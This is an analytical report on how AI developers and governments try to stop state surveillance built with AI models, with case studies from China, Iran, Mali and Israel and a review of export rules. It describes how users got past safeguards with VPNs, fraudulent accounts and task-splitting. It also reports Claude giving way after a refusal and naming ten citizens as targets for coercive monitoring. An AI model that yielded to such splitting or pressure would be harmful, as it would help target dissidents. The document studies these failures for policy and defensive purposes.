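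A buyer of an open-weight model downloads the files once and can then run the model on site without sending requests to an outside server. The developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

Many systems use models accessed by more than one route. Engineers may write the software with help from a model on a direct account, then install an open-weight model to run it. The developer of the first model can see the software being built but not how it is used.

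### How a developer enforces its rules

Enforcement starts when someone opens an account. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran. A developer can infer a user's country from their internet address and phone number, but a virtual private network (VPN) hides the address by sending traffic through another country. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian propaganda workers who used VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. Anthropic identified them partly because they repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude.

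Region blocks also don't stop a police force in a country where the developer is willing to sell. An identity check might help there. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that, from 8 July 2026, Anthropic can require some users to provide a government ID and a selfie. The company said this applied to a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged for possible violations but not banned. A passport identifies the person who opened an account but not their employer, so the consultant in Mali could probably have passed the check.

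Well-resourced organisations can also obtain accounts in bulk. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, made through more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. The exchanges were allegedly used to train a rival model on Claude's answers, not for surveillance, but the accounts still got past registration, and someone designing a police database would need only one such account.

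After registration, developers rely on automated screening. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, examines requests and answers and flags those that look prohibited. As with a face watch list, most alerts can be false when the target is rare. Suppose customers hold 100 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them concern forbidden surveillance. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 900 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. If one person can check 200 alerts a day, the developer would need about 500 reviewers for this category alone.

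The figures are invented, but they show why a developer would rather look for patterns than judge each request separately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes such an approach. An account that asks for a briefing in a police format every morning is much easier to notice than a single odd question, but a consultant writing database code looks like any other programmer.

Human investigators then examine suspicious accounts, link them to others and compare the conversations with public sources. Some leads come from outside the company. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an operator in the Central African Republic. The operator mainly produced propaganda but had also organised regular tracking of opposition politicians.

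The model itself can refuse a request immediately, without an investigator. Refusals work best when a request is openly harmful. Two linked Iranian security units used 16 Claude accounts to build surveillance tools. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the software. In another Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from someone writing malware, but did less well when the user split the work into smaller tasks.

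Surveillance software is easy to split into separate requests to an AI model because most of its parts have ordinary uses. A model that refused every request for code to read number plates would also refuse engineers working on a toll road, so it has to judge the purpose from what the user chooses to reveal.

The last measure is to close the account or end the contract. This stops anything that needs the developer's servers, but the customer keeps any code, documents or model files it has already obtained.

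### What OpenAI found on its own accounts

In February 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it had banned a group of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) reports that the users had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool searched social media for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights protests, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

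One of the accounts debugged code for the tool. In that code, the model named most often for analysing the posts was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and could not tell whether anyone had deployed the code.

In The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025), Meta replied that if its model was involved, it was probably one of many available to the users, including Chinese ones. It added that limits on some Western technology might not matter much to bad actors, since Chinese companies were releasing open models just as fast. Meta is probably right about the alternatives, because other code from the same account referred to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. But Meta did not address enforcement. It attaches a use policy to Llama but cannot see or switch off a copy on someone else's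 computer. OpenAI could act only because the users had also used ChatGPT for help with sales and debugging.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes bans on users apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said it was for a government client.

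Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in western China whom the state watches closely. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of journeys by people it classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. The proposal did not define this category.

Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and the one with the travel proposal did not ask for help building the system. OpenAI could not verify that any government agency had used either tool. Comparing bookings with police records is mainly a database query and needs no language model. The bans therefore removed a writing assistant from two surveillance projects, and it is unknown whether either went further.

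OpenAI also banned users who were looking into particular people. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information and did not identify the funders or organisers, so these users got little more than a search engine would have given them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case involving a single account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

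That campaign was propaganda, but the user's other reports also described monitoring and profiling. According to one, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. If this is true, the police had already installed the kind of software they would need after losing access to ChatGPT.

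*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that used vocabulary typical of China's public security system. The users asked for assessments of the risks to public opinion from protests, crowd movements in Shanghai and traffic enforcement. They also asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send alerts. The model produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it. The users had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, and OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

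These bans took away help with writing, coding and research. None of OpenAI's reports on them describes a ban stopping a working monitoring system.

### Chinese police units that used Claude

Some of Anthropic's cases are closer to daily police work. A municipal cyber-police unit in China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run a system that monitored online opinion, queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports on sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so its staff could repeat the method. The bureau also asked for the assembly point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

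In a related case, someone at a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked inconsistently, and that in another of these cases Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

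Anthropic found police units running routine work on Claude, while OpenAI found mostly drafts and proposals. The reason for this difference is unclear. Claude Code may suit this kind of automation, or Anthropic may have looked harder or disclosed more. OpenAI described its October cases as consistent with use by individuals rather than adoption by institutions, but also called them "a limited snapshot".

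### Microsoft and the Israeli military's recordings

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Israel's military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibit this kind of use. On 25 September Microsoft withdrew some services. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, had broken the company's terms. The unit's system collected millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank.

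Microsoft had always known that the customer was Israel's defence ministry, so an identity check would not have helped, but it apparently could not see the content. The ministry intercepted the calls with its own resources, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. Cloud companies generally promise not to read what customers store, and hospitals and banks depend on that promise as much as armies do. Journalists therefore discovered the use, and Microsoft acted seven weeks after they published.

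The withdrawal was also narrow. Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* reports that Microsoft declined to explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Amnesty International noted that the company still supplied the defence ministry with other products, including some for security and military purposes.

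Even so, the case shows that a supplier can withdraw services from the security forces of a close US ally when the evidence is public and its own contract forbids the use. Few safe-city buyers face such scrutiny. The Guardian worked with two Israeli and Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. In a country with a weak press, a police force could use a cloud service for years before anyone reported it. A developer whose model the cloud company resells would be one step further from the customer than Microsoft, which controlled the service itself.

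Resellers can also mislead buyers about which model they are using. Anthropic found criminals who posed as discount resellers of Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the Anthropic passwords of people who signed up. A police force that bought from such a reseller would get neither Claude nor Anthropic's safeguards, and would expose its data to criminals.

### Integrators and their customers

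In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial surveillance platform. Anthropic concluded that the work was by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The platform mapped the locations of social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf and sorted them into six groups, including clerical, military and youth. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's group, location and political leanings, with a confidence rating.

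Anthropic could identify the vendor but had to guess who its customers were. The platform produced briefings in formal Arabic, in the style of a government report, so the customers were probably in the Gulf. If Anthropic had sold to them directly, it could have asked each one what the system was for.

The ban came while the platform was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages against real targets. This is the best published example of a ban arriving in time, but the ban's lasting effect is less certain. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a similar S2T product from a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The company was therefore already in this business and could presumably rebuild the missing part with another model.

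Two other cases involve contractors at earlier stages of a sale. A user in Iran designed software for a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with equipment that captures the identifiers of nearby mobile phones. This is the published case closest to an actual safe-city system. Another user, whom Anthropic judged with low confidence to be a contractor for Chinese state security, drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at government bureaus. The same user was also trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Anthropic banned both users, but its report does not establish whether anyone finished or bought the products.

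Anthropic has more leverage over an integrator that openly uses Claude in its product, because ending the contract would force the integrator to replace the model for every customer at once. The vendors in Anthropic's report used Claude as a development tool instead, and most of what they had made would still be usable if they lost their accounts.

### Mali's platform on local models

The platform in Mali, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for the platform, which was built for the state intelligence service. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, place individuals on watch lists tied to a location, and match them against the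 national biometric register.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. According to Anthropic, the consultant designed the platform to get round that requirement. The component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number does not require a warrant by default and keeps the results indefinitely.

The finished platform runs entirely on the intelligence service's premises, using local models that Anthropic does not name. Anthropic banned the consultant and concluded that the ban had disrupted the design work but not the deployment. Anthropic does not mention any refusals by Claude in its account of the case.

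Phone interception systems differ from safe-city systems, but engineers build both by connecting data sources to registers and watch lists. A developer whose model helps with this engineering can interrupt it only while the work is under way. Mali's platform also had an unusually clear warning sign, because few legitimate projects involve removing a warrant check. Automated screening could look for requests to remove one, but a user who expected this could leave the check out from the start.

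### Why a count of bans does not measure misuse

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The total covers every kind of abuse, including scams, so readers can infer little from it about surveillance. Even a separate total for surveillance would be hard to interpret.

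Prohibited use is hard to measure partly because developers must decide whether to count accounts or organisations. The two Iranian units had 16 accounts between them, a man in Bangladesh who produced fake news rotated through 29, and Anthropic attributed more than 3,500 to Alibaba. A developer that counted accounts would report Alibaba as more than 200 times as large a problem as the Iranian units, but might rank the two units above Alibaba if it counted organisations.

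A larger difficulty is that the number of bans depends on two unknowns:

bans = prohibited users on the service × share of them that the developer catches

If the number of bans doubles, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have become twice as good at detecting it. A fall to zero could mean that the rules work, that the developer has cut its investigators, or that every offender has moved to an open-weight model. Ban counts also exclude people who never used the service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different models at different stages of their work, so each company sees only part of it.

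The published cases are not a random sample. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found. Most of the surveillance cases concern China or Iran, which may reflect who does this work or where investigators look. A user in China on a VPN breaks OpenAI's access rules whatever the request, while a police analyst in a friendly country, with a valid account and a local phone number, gives a developer much less reason to investigate.

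Developers could measure how much prohibited use they miss by hiring testers to pose as interior ministries and integrators. They could give the testers realistic prohibited projects to attempt, then record what share the safeguards catch and how long it takes. A similar test with known volunteers shows how often a face-recognition system misses someone.

They could also compare two independent ways of finding offenders. If one method finds *a* accounts, another finds *b*, and *m* accounts appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

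total ≈ (a × b) / m

Suppose automated screening finds 60 surveillance accounts, outside tips lead to 40, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12, or 200. The developer has found 88 different accounts, so it has missed about 112. The estimate is probably too low, because both methods are likely to find the same careless users. Outsiders would still learn much more from it than from the count of 88 alone.

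Reports would also be more useful if they included the time between the first prohibited request and the ban, and what the customer had received by then. These details matter more to the people of Mali than the number of accounts Anthropic closed.

### Whether the policies make a difference

Sceptics can argue that usage policies barely affect surveillance. Face watch lists and number-plate alerts don't need these developers' models, and open-weight models can do much of the rest. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) partly supports this view. It reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or enforcement caused them too much friction.

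Klein's remark also shows that the rules hinder users, because people who met no obstacle would not have moved. How much the rules hinder them depends on the task. Sorting social media posts by political opinion is easy for a modern model, and the Qianyue code relied on a small one. Losing access to the best models would hardly affect such a system. Axios notes that none of the surveillance users in Anthropic's report had access to the company's most powerful models.

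The consultant in Mali used Claude for work that would otherwise have required a team of engineers. With a weaker model, the work would probably have involved more mistakes, taken longer or needed more staff. Losing access to Claude would most hinder a government with little money and few programmers, but only if it happened before the platform was finished, because building a platform is harder than running one.

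Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. One Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Without Claude, the office would have to hire analysts again or switch to another model, and switching is presumably much easier.

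The evidence on whether bans and refusals delay prohibited use is mixed. The ban on S2T interrupted a pilot. OpenAI's refusal to help plan the campaign against Takaichi did not visibly slow it, since the user was reporting on its progress about two weeks later. Even a short delay can matter if an election falls within it, but no published case shows that a ban protected voters this way.

A policy also gives a company grounds to refuse a customer it would rather not offend. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft could tell Israeli officials that they had broken terms already in force. Employees and activists who had protested against the contract could point to the same terms. Without those terms, Microsoft would have had to continue the service or risk a claim for breach of contract.

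Enforcement burdens people who have done nothing wrong. A company's screening software examines private conversations, and an identity check gives the company a user's passport and a template of their face. Dissidents in Iran who want to use Claude have to get around the same regional block as the security services. A wrongly flagged journalist may have to choose between losing the account and handing over documents that could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

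Bans can also produce public evidence, though companies differ in how much they disclose. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not name the Israeli unit when he announced the withdrawal, and OpenAI did not name the agencies behind its cases. Anthropic named S2T, the Malian intelligence service and Lakana 360, and described how the platform avoids the need for a warrant. Malian lawyers and journalists can now ask which court, if any, authorised the platform's searches.

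## What exporting states, lenders and buyer countries can require

European export rules mostly don't cover ordinary safe-city systems, and the US government now promotes sales of complete AI systems abroad. Lenders and buyer governments can demand more than exporting states do, because they can set terms before anyone pays for the equipment. In September 2026, while the South African state was still looking for a supplier, the country's data-protection regulator said the face recognition in a police camera tender was prohibited by default.

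### Public controls in late 2026

| Control | Trigger | Who decides | What it covers | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU control list | A company wants to export a listed item from the EU | National licensing authority | Phone interception, hacking software, some forensic tools | Street cameras and anything else not on the list |
| EU rule for unlisted items | The authority warns the exporter, or the exporter learns of an intended abuse | National licensing authority | Products designed mainly for covert surveillance | Cameras in public places and probably most software that works with them |
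| EU AI Act | Someone sells or uses an AI system in the EU, or uses its output there | National authorities and courts | Certain uses, including live face recognition by police | Systems that police use entirely outside the EU |
| US Entity List | A company wants to supply US goods or technology to a listed firm | US Commerce Department | Supplies to Hikvision, Dahua and others | What those firms sell to other countries |
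| US chip rule of November 2026 | A company wants to sell AI chips to certain data centres abroad | US Commerce Department | Advanced chips | Cameras and face-matching software |

### The EU's rule for unlisted surveillance items

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its annex lists more than 1,800 items that need an export licence. Article 5 adds a "catch-all" for surveillance products not on the list. If a national licensing authority tells an exporter that such a product may be meant for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, the export needs a licence. An exporter that discovers such a purpose itself must report it to the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

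The catch-all applies only to products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024) say that covert surveillance must be the product's main design purpose, and that surveillance is covert when people cannot objectively expect it. They exclude cameras that film people in public spaces, even high-resolution ones. Face recognition that analyses stored video could qualify, but only if it was designed for covert surveillance. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies the arms trade, doubts that software fed by visible street cameras could meet that condition.

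Other passages in the guidelines support a broader reading. A system that combines cameras with AI could be covered as a whole, even though the cameras alone are not. Surveillance in a public place can also be covert if the operator uses the data for purposes that people don't know about. Drivers in Conakry might know that cameras measure congestion but not that the police match their faces to a register. On this reading, the rule could cover function creep, but only if the exporter knew of the second use before the sale, and function creep usually happens afterwards.

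An exporter of number-plate readers could also argue that its product falls outside the controls because it monitors cars, and the guidelines do not count the surveillance of objects as surveillance of people. That argument is weak if the contract also connects the readers to the vehicle register, since the police would then be tracking the cars' owners.

The exporter's duty to report depends on what it knows, and it must take steps to find out whether its product will be misused. The possibility of misuse is not enough to trigger the duty. A European company that wanted to sell face-matching software to Uganda's police today could hardly plead ignorance, because the force announced in 2020 that it was using such software to find protesters. The company would still have to judge whether those searches amounted to "internal repression", which the EU defines through examples such as torture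 and arbitrary detention. Its lawyers could argue that the police were looking for people who had attacked officers.

Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) criticises this arrangement because it relies on companies to report risks that could lose them a sale. Germany's export authority warns companies that "passivity does not protect", but the guidelines recommend most of the checks without requiring them. SIPRI found in October 2024 that authorities and exporters had made little use of the catch-all, probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked examples, but the guidelines include none.

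Export application figures suggest that the EU's controls are rarely applied to street surveillance. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states received 320 applications to export surveillance items in 2024. Of these, 233 concerned phone interception, 46 software for monitoring communications and 18 hacking software. The other 23 covered all remaining items, so very few can have been for face recognition.

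Member states approved 293 applications and refused 13, about 4% of those they decided. The low refusal rate may mean that the authorities are lenient or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. The figures also leave out any safe-city supplier that doesn't apply because it believes the rule does not cover its product.

Human Rights Watch sent information requests to all 27 EU member states and found exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda, one of the 11 countries in the IDS study. A licence does not prove misuse, but outsiders have little chance of checking because the Commission publishes the types of technology and the destinations in separate lists. Readers cannot tell, for example, where licensed interception systems went.

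The EU may change these rules. The European Commission (2026) has begun evaluating the whole regulation, and MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported that a public consultation would run until 15 October. The Commission said changes might be needed to address new security threats and to reduce the burden on business, aims that could conflict. The simplest change for safe cities would be to add police face recognition to the control list, so that the need for a licence no longer depended on whether the surveillance was covert. Member states need not wait for the EU to act. Germany and Spain already control systems for storing surveillance data, which are not on the EU list.

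### The AI Act's reach

The EU's AI Act limits live face recognition by police. It applies to AI systems sold or used in the EU, and to foreign systems whose output is used there, but it has no rule on exports. A company in Lyon may therefore sell face recognition software to police in Kampala without meeting the conditions that police in Lyon must meet before they scan a crowd with it, as long as nobody uses the software's output in the EU.

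One argument for this limit is that the EU has no authority over Ugandan policing. But it does have authority over companies in Lyon, and it already controls their exports of interception equipment. A similar control on face recognition would fit better in the Dual-Use Regulation, whose licensing authorities already assess foreign customers.

### American restrictions and American promotion

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hikvision and Dahua on its Entity List over their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs. American companies need a licence to supply a listed firm. The listing can make it harder for Hikvision to obtain US components, but it does not prohibit Hikvision from selling cameras to Zambia or Zambia from buying them.

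Other US controls also cover components more than finished systems. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The rule could hinder a government that wants to run large language models in such a data centre, but street cameras and face watch lists don't depend on those chips. SIPRI reports that in July 2024 the United States considered adding face recognition to its control list, which would affect safe-city projects more directly.

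A US executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages, made up of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to apply, and *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) counted 78 applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages in mid-November, by which time the programme had replaced "AI" in its name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". US diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments, and the companies get referrals for federal finance and faster reviews of their export licences.

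The Commerce Secretary decides which packages serve the national interest, after consulting other departments. The criteria cover the end use and the end user as matters of national security, and include no explicit human rights test, although applicants must describe their privacy and security measures. A group of companies can win approval without naming a buyer, so officials may approve a package before there is any police force to assess. From 30 November companies can also apply for single deals. A rights test would work better there, because the customer is usually known.

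The programme favours markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between US technology and that of a "country of concern", such as China. If it succeeds, some cities will buy American systems instead of Chinese ones, but residents would be safer from police misuse only if the new contracts had better safeguards, which the programme does not require.

### Whether restrictions stop sales or move them

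No one has measured well how often refused buyers find another supplier. Hikvision's listing in 2019 did not end its sales in Africa. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), a law firm's summary of the IDS study, still names it among the companies whose equipment Chinese loans pay for. Companies from several other countries compete for the same contracts, so buyers have alternatives, but this does not show that any particular restriction led a buyer to switch.

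Researchers could follow refused buyers to measure how many turn to other suppliers. Suppose an authority refuses 13 sales and nine of the buyers obtain a similar system elsewhere within two years. The refusals would have prevented four of the 13 purchases in that period. The other nine refusals may still have had some effect if the replacements cost more, arrived later or worked less well. A study would need the item, destination and date of each refusal, which cannot be matched using the Commission's separate lists.

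EU members tell each other when they refuse an export licence, so that a company cannot simply try the same sale from another member state. No similar arrangement covers China, Israel and the Gulf. Export controls therefore probably have most effect on products that only a few countries make well. These may include phone-hacking tools but do not include street cameras.

### What lenders and aid agencies can attach to money

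A lender can ask for a human rights assessment before it approves a project. According to CMS, none of the 11 governments in the IDS study carried one out. A useful assessment would list each function of the system, the databases it can search, the law that limits those searches and the record of the force that will use the system. It would also examine whether a less intrusive system could do the job. The people who write it need the power to remove a function or stop the loan, and more time than the five working days that the EU's trust-fund committee sometimes had.

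Publishing the contract and the loan agreement lets legislators compare prices and see what the police are getting. The Philippine loan agreement is public, so publication is possible even with Chinese finance. Once the cameras are running, audit rights should allow an auditor to enter the command centre without notice and read the record of watch-list entries and searches.

Suspension is the hardest condition to make effective, because a lender can withhold only money it has not yet paid. If a bank lends $100 million and pays it out as the equipment arrives over two years, it then has nothing left to withhold. If it instead keeps back $20 million for software licences and five years of maintenance, it can still put pressure on the buyer in the fourth year. The contract should separate these payments by function, so that a dispute about face recognition does not shut down the emergency telephone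 line.

A loan agreement should also let the lender suspend payments over breaches it can readily prove, such as the police refusing to let an auditor in or searching for a face without the approval their own rules require. CMS reports that surveillance was used to monitor Kenyan activists during the protests of 2024 and 2025 and that several of them were later abducted. Proving that the cameras it financed contributed to an abduction would be much harder for a lender, and one that had to do so before suspending payments would probably never suspend them.

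Governments can avoid strict lenders by borrowing from China, which limits what loan conditions can achieve but doesn't make them useless. A $100 million loan with a grant element of 40% saves the borrower $40 million. A government that wanted the system for traffic and emergencies would be foolish to give that up to avoid an audit costing $500,000 a year. One that wanted to track its opponents might well refuse the loan, but the lender would at least not have funded the surveillance.

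In CIVICUS's interview, Wakabi calls on donors and exporting states to attach stricter safeguards to both finance and exports. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the new US programme can refer companies to the US Export-Import Bank, which started an initiative for AI exports in May 2026. The bank could require an assessment and an audit clause for any loan for police technology.

### What a buyer country's law has to do

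Wakabi also wants buyer governments to commission independent rights assessments, open their procurement to the public, and let courts and parliaments examine the systems. None of the 11 countries has an adequate legal framework, so most of this would need new legislation.

A new law can make matters worse. CMS reports a warning from Bulelani Jili that governments often legitimise surveillance through legislation. A law stating that "the police may use cameras to protect public order" would make almost any search legal. A law that allowed a face search only with a judge's order, for a named person suspected of a serious crime, would forbid most searches. Both would fill the legal gap that IDS identified, so asking whether a country has a surveillance law is not enough.

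### South Africa's body-camera tender

South Africa is not among the 11 countries and has a general data-protection law with its own regulator, but its police sought face recognition without a law to govern it. Van Rooyen (2026) reported on 10 September in *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition* that tender documents asked for the function on officers' body cameras and set no quantities. Burt (2026) adds in *South Africa seeks facial recognition for police body, dashboard cameras* that the system would also cover dashboard cameras. The State Information Technology Agency is running the tender for the police, and the supplier would deliver and maintain the equipment, according to Guest (2026) in *Top ICT tenders*.

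Unlike most surveillance equipment, body cameras are usually meant to keep a check on the police. Roux (2026), in *Body-worn cameras could police the police*, argues that the cameras could help restore public trust in a force that has lost it, but asks who will govern them, since the officer decides when to record. Adding face recognition would turn the camera towards identifying the people the officer meets, which does nothing to hold the officer to account.

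Under the three tests for safety-washing, the result depends largely on how the police justify the purchase. If they say the cameras are meant to make officers accountable, face recognition clearly goes beyond that aim. If they say the aim is to find wanted people on the street, face recognition fits it, but the safeguards are still missing. The tender gives no quantities, so it could lead to a trial with 50 cameras or a national system with many thousands, and nobody can judge whether the safeguards or the budget are proportionate.

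The Information Regulator responded within days. *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules* (2026), also by van Rooyen, reports the regulator's view that the Protection of Personal Information Act (Popia) prohibits the face recognition by default. A default prohibition can have exceptions, and the police may argue that one applies to them. Even so, the regulator cited a specific law before the state had a supplier. In Belize, the cameras were already up when a reporter asked which law allowed them.

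At this stage, the agency can still remove the function cheaply by amending the tender. After signing, it might have to compensate the supplier, and officers would have begun to rely on the alerts. Microsoft bans the use of its software for live face recognition with police body cameras, but a bidder could use another company's software, so the regulator is still needed.

South African courts can also strike down laws that Parliament passes without proper public participation. The Constitutional Court did so with the country's new Procurement Act, according to Bizcommunity's *Procurement Act struck down by Concourt*. The case did not concern surveillance, and it removed rules on public purchasing rather than adding any. But it gives Parliament a strong reason to hold real hearings if it drafts a law on face recognition. Institutions with less power can also change a purchase, as the Philippine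 planning agency did when it insisted on signed local agreements.

### Contract terms that answer the three tests

A buyer can write safeguards into a contract before its parliament has passed a law. These six terms would cover the main gaps:

| Term | What it requires | Test it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The buyer publishes the problem, the places and the measure of success with the contract | Justification |
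| Proof of results | An independent evaluator reports on results, and part of the price depends on them | Support: evidence |
| Law before activation | The supplier keeps face matching switched off until a law limits it and an independent body can approve searches | Support: safeguards |
| Closed list of functions | The system performs only the functions and searches only the databases in a published annex | Scope |
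| Protected records | The system logs every search, watch-list entry and change of settings, and an outside auditor can read the log | Support and scope |
| Expiry | Each intrusive function stops after a year unless the overseer renews it and publishes the reasons | Support and scope |

The supplier can enforce the activation and expiry terms with a separate software licence for each function. The police could still copy the footage and run another company's face-matching software on it, so the annex also has to cover exports of footage, and it should set the position and resolution of the cameras.

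In South Africa, the agency could buy the body cameras now and keep face recognition as an option it may take up only after Parliament passes a law. It would also have to state how many cameras it wants and what they are for. If the purpose is accountability, one measure of success could be the share of complaints against officers for which usable video exists.

A contract binds only its signatories, and in a safe-city purchase both may be content to ignore these terms, because the police want the functions and the supplier wants the next order. Somebody else therefore needs the right to enforce the contract, such as the data-protection regulator, the lender or a resident whose face the police have searched for. Otherwise the six terms could themselves become safety-washing, because a minister could cite them as safeguards even though nobody applies them.

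### Objections

Suppliers and ministries may object to the cost. On a system as expensive as Zambia's, 2% of the price would be $4.2 million, enough for $420,000 of auditing a year for ten years. That is not much for a national project, though a town with 30 cameras would need a simpler arrangement. Delay is the more serious problem. If parliament takes three years to pass a law, the police go three years without a function that might have helped them find a kidnapper. The activation term does at least let the radios, the emergency number and the traffic cameras start working at once.

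Secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosure in some cases than in others. The European Commission told Human Rights Watch that it reports technologies and destinations separately because so few companies export such items that detailed figures could identify them. That may be true, but it protects the companies' commercial interests and has little to do with police operations. Human Rights Watch replies that the current regulation requires the technology and destination to be public, but not the company's name, though it wants future reports to name the exporter too. A contract can keep the names on a watch list and the exact layout of the control room secret while making its functions, price and legal basis public.

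Governments can also object that foreign lenders and exporters should not write their police laws. The objection has some merit when it comes from a country with an elected parliament, especially if the lender's own police scan crowds. Lenders can partly answer it by applying the same conditions to every borrower and by asking for a law without dictating its details. They are also free not to lend, since sovereignty does not entitle a government to foreign money or software. The objection is weakest where the demand comes from the country's own regulator, as in South Africa.

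The most difficult objection is that the government may control the overseer. A president who appoints the judges and the data-protection commissioner can get approval for any search. The expiry term helps a little, because the function lapses if the overseer does nothing, and an overseer who renews it has to give reasons in public. An auditor whom the lender chooses and pays is harder to pressure, at least until the loan is repaid. These safeguards will not work where the government also controls the press and can expel the auditor. A lender there has little reason to trust the buyer's promises, and if it still wants to pay for traffic management, it should finance only vehicle counters and cameras that cannot record a recognisable face.
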